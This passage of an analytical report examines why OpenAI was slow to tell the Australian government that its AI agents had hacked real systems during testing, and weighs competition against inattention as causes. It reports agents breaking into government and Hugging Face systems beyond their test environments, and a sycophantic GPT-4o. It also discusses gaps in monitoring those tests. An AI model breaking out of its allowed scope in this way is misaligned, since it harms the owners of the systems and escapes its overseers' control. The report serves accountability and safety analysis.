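Kwon gave the inquiry two reasons for how the company reported the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, which explains why the message was late. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he says that people were thinking about the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That outlook explains why the message went to a general inbox and not to a minister.

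Waiting for facts was at least partly a choice, though perhaps not one that anybody weighed properly. The staff could see the embarrassment of sending a government a wrong or incomplete report, but the harm from silence fell on Australian officials, who could not check or repair a system they didn't know had a problem. A security team naturally asks which system the model entered, much as most of the sales executives in Simon and Dearborn's study saw a sales problem in the troubled company they read about. A team that deals with governments would have asked who needed to know.

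Self-interest is another possible explanation. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role in the attack on the day it discovered that role, but Hugging Face had already found the attack and was looking for the culprit. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it. A company that considers only its own losses has little reason to hurry to report a breach like that. OpenAI also began releasing Astra on 3 September, a week before the e-mail.

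However, the evidence for this is thin. Two of the organisations affected by Anthropic's tests had not noticed anything either, and Anthropic told them within three days. OpenAI did eventually write to Australia, and it has informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The dates are only suggestive without internal messages from August, which could show whether anyone connected the notice with the release of Astra.

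American law did not require OpenAI to disclose such incidents, as Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September. The European Union gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident to its AI Office, or two days for the most severe. Under a 15-day rule in Australia, the e-mail of 10 September would have been on time only if OpenAI had learned of the breach on or after 26 August. Such a deadline would also have stopped staff from waiting until they understood everything.

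OpenAI now says it will notify those affected even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. When an agent got into a New South Wales government system in the autumn, the company told the state within 48 hours. It credited the quick notice to new monitoring that raises an alarm during training. Such a quick improvement suggests that the earlier delay came mostly from habits and missing procedures, though by then an angry government was also watching OpenAI.

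### What former employees say

Former employees know things that official accounts leave out. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In his three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

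Robinson argues that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that OpenAI's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. The company calls its method iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Robinson wants OpenAI to learn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which can't rely on trial and error.

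If he is right, OpenAI deliberately chose to fix problems as they came up, so it didn't need to weigh each risk in advance. This approach can work well when faults are visible and reversible. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, although it couldn't undo any harm the model had already done. The approach works badly when the company learns of the harm weeks later, or from the victim.

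OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and monitoring its models in real time. OpenAI did pause in August and September, but that doesn't answer Robinson's main criticism. Both pauses followed failures, which is how a company would behave if it dealt with problems only as they arose.

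Other departures point to different causes. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, left in May 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He seems to describe a decision about priorities. Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, warning that OpenAI was building an economic engine with "strong incentives to override its own rules" (Tech Brew, 2026). She was predicting where commercial pressure would lead, and her warning doesn't show that anyone had already broken a rule.

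Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026, made a similar criticism of the company. He wrote in his farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He did not say exactly why he was leaving, so outsiders can't tell whether he meant conscious compromises or good intentions that people failed to act on in their daily work.

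Resignation letters are a biased sample because satisfied employees seldom write them. People who stay are biased the other way, since many own shares and all need to get along with their managers. Robinson's testimony is the most useful because he worked on so many launches and describes a way of working that others could confirm or deny. It would be stronger if he or a colleague could name a launch where someone asked for another test and didn't get it.

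Turnover can make warnings easier to miss. Gizmodo lists several safety leaders who left OpenAI between 2024 and 2026, and two safety-related teams that OpenAI dissolved. When a team breaks up, the people who remember why a precaution existed may leave. Nobody has shown that turnover contributed to the events of May to July, but the internal review could check whether the staff who saw the message board still had an obvious person to tell.

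### Was it rational not to look?

A defender of the competition account could accept all of this and still deny that inattention was the real cause. Checks take people, computing power and time. A developer in a close race might sensibly skip some of them, knowing that it will occasionally miss something, and this is what going faster means in the race models.

Suppose that checking a test environment costs 1 unit, and that without the check there is a 1 per cent chance of a break-in that costs the developer 60 and outsiders 540. On average, the check would save the developer 0.6, which is less than it costs, so the developer skips it, although it would save the developer and outsiders 6 in total. This can happen without anyone being careless, but each missed warning would later look like an oversight.

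Several facts fit this reading. OpenAI had an automatic reviewer in its products, which customers see, but not in its hacking tests. The monitoring OpenAI added after the break-in uses a lot of computing power, so a company saves a good deal by doing without it. Commercial pressure was also strong. In September, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as struggling to balance safety research against new models while they prepared to sell shares to the public. It also reported that on 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the break-in, OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

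Axios reported that Meta also admitted, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems during testing. When three competitors make similar mistakes, a shared cause is likely. The cause might be competition, or models might have become better at hacking faster than anyone's test procedures improved. To help tell which, outsiders could compare these companies with a developer under little competitive pressure, if they could find one with equally capable models and see its records.

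This reading doesn't explain why the companies missed some precautions that required almost no effort. Anthropic or Irregular could have tested a connection. Someone at OpenAI could have told the leaders on 5 July what other staff had learned in May and June. Even a company in a race has little reason to risk losing weeks of training to save an hour on a conversation.

A developer that had calculated the costs would also have changed its decision as its models improved. In the example, if a more capable model raises the chance of a break-in from 1 to 3 per cent, checking saves the developer 1.8 units and is worth its cost. The developer should then add the check before any accident. OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their checks only after accidents. OpenAI wrote that its earlier controls had balanced security and usefulness according to its understanding of the threat at the time, so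 it may have weighed the two sensibly once but waited too long to do it again.

OpenAI has ended up paying for much of the monitoring anyway. It is reviewing its tests back to November 2025, and searching past activity costs more than $500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 specialised chips, according to Information Age. Skipping the checks may still have been rational, because a reasonable gamble can lose. But OpenAI can now use the bill to estimate its losses much better than it could in June.

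Competition can also contribute to inattention. Executives worried about a rival may assign only a few people to watch the tests, and those people may then miss a warning that nobody chose to ignore. Budgets would be the best evidence of how much competition contributed. If managers had turned down requests for more monitoring because a launch was close, competition would explain much of what happened. If nobody had asked for more monitoring, the companies could have prevented some of these failures without falling behind.
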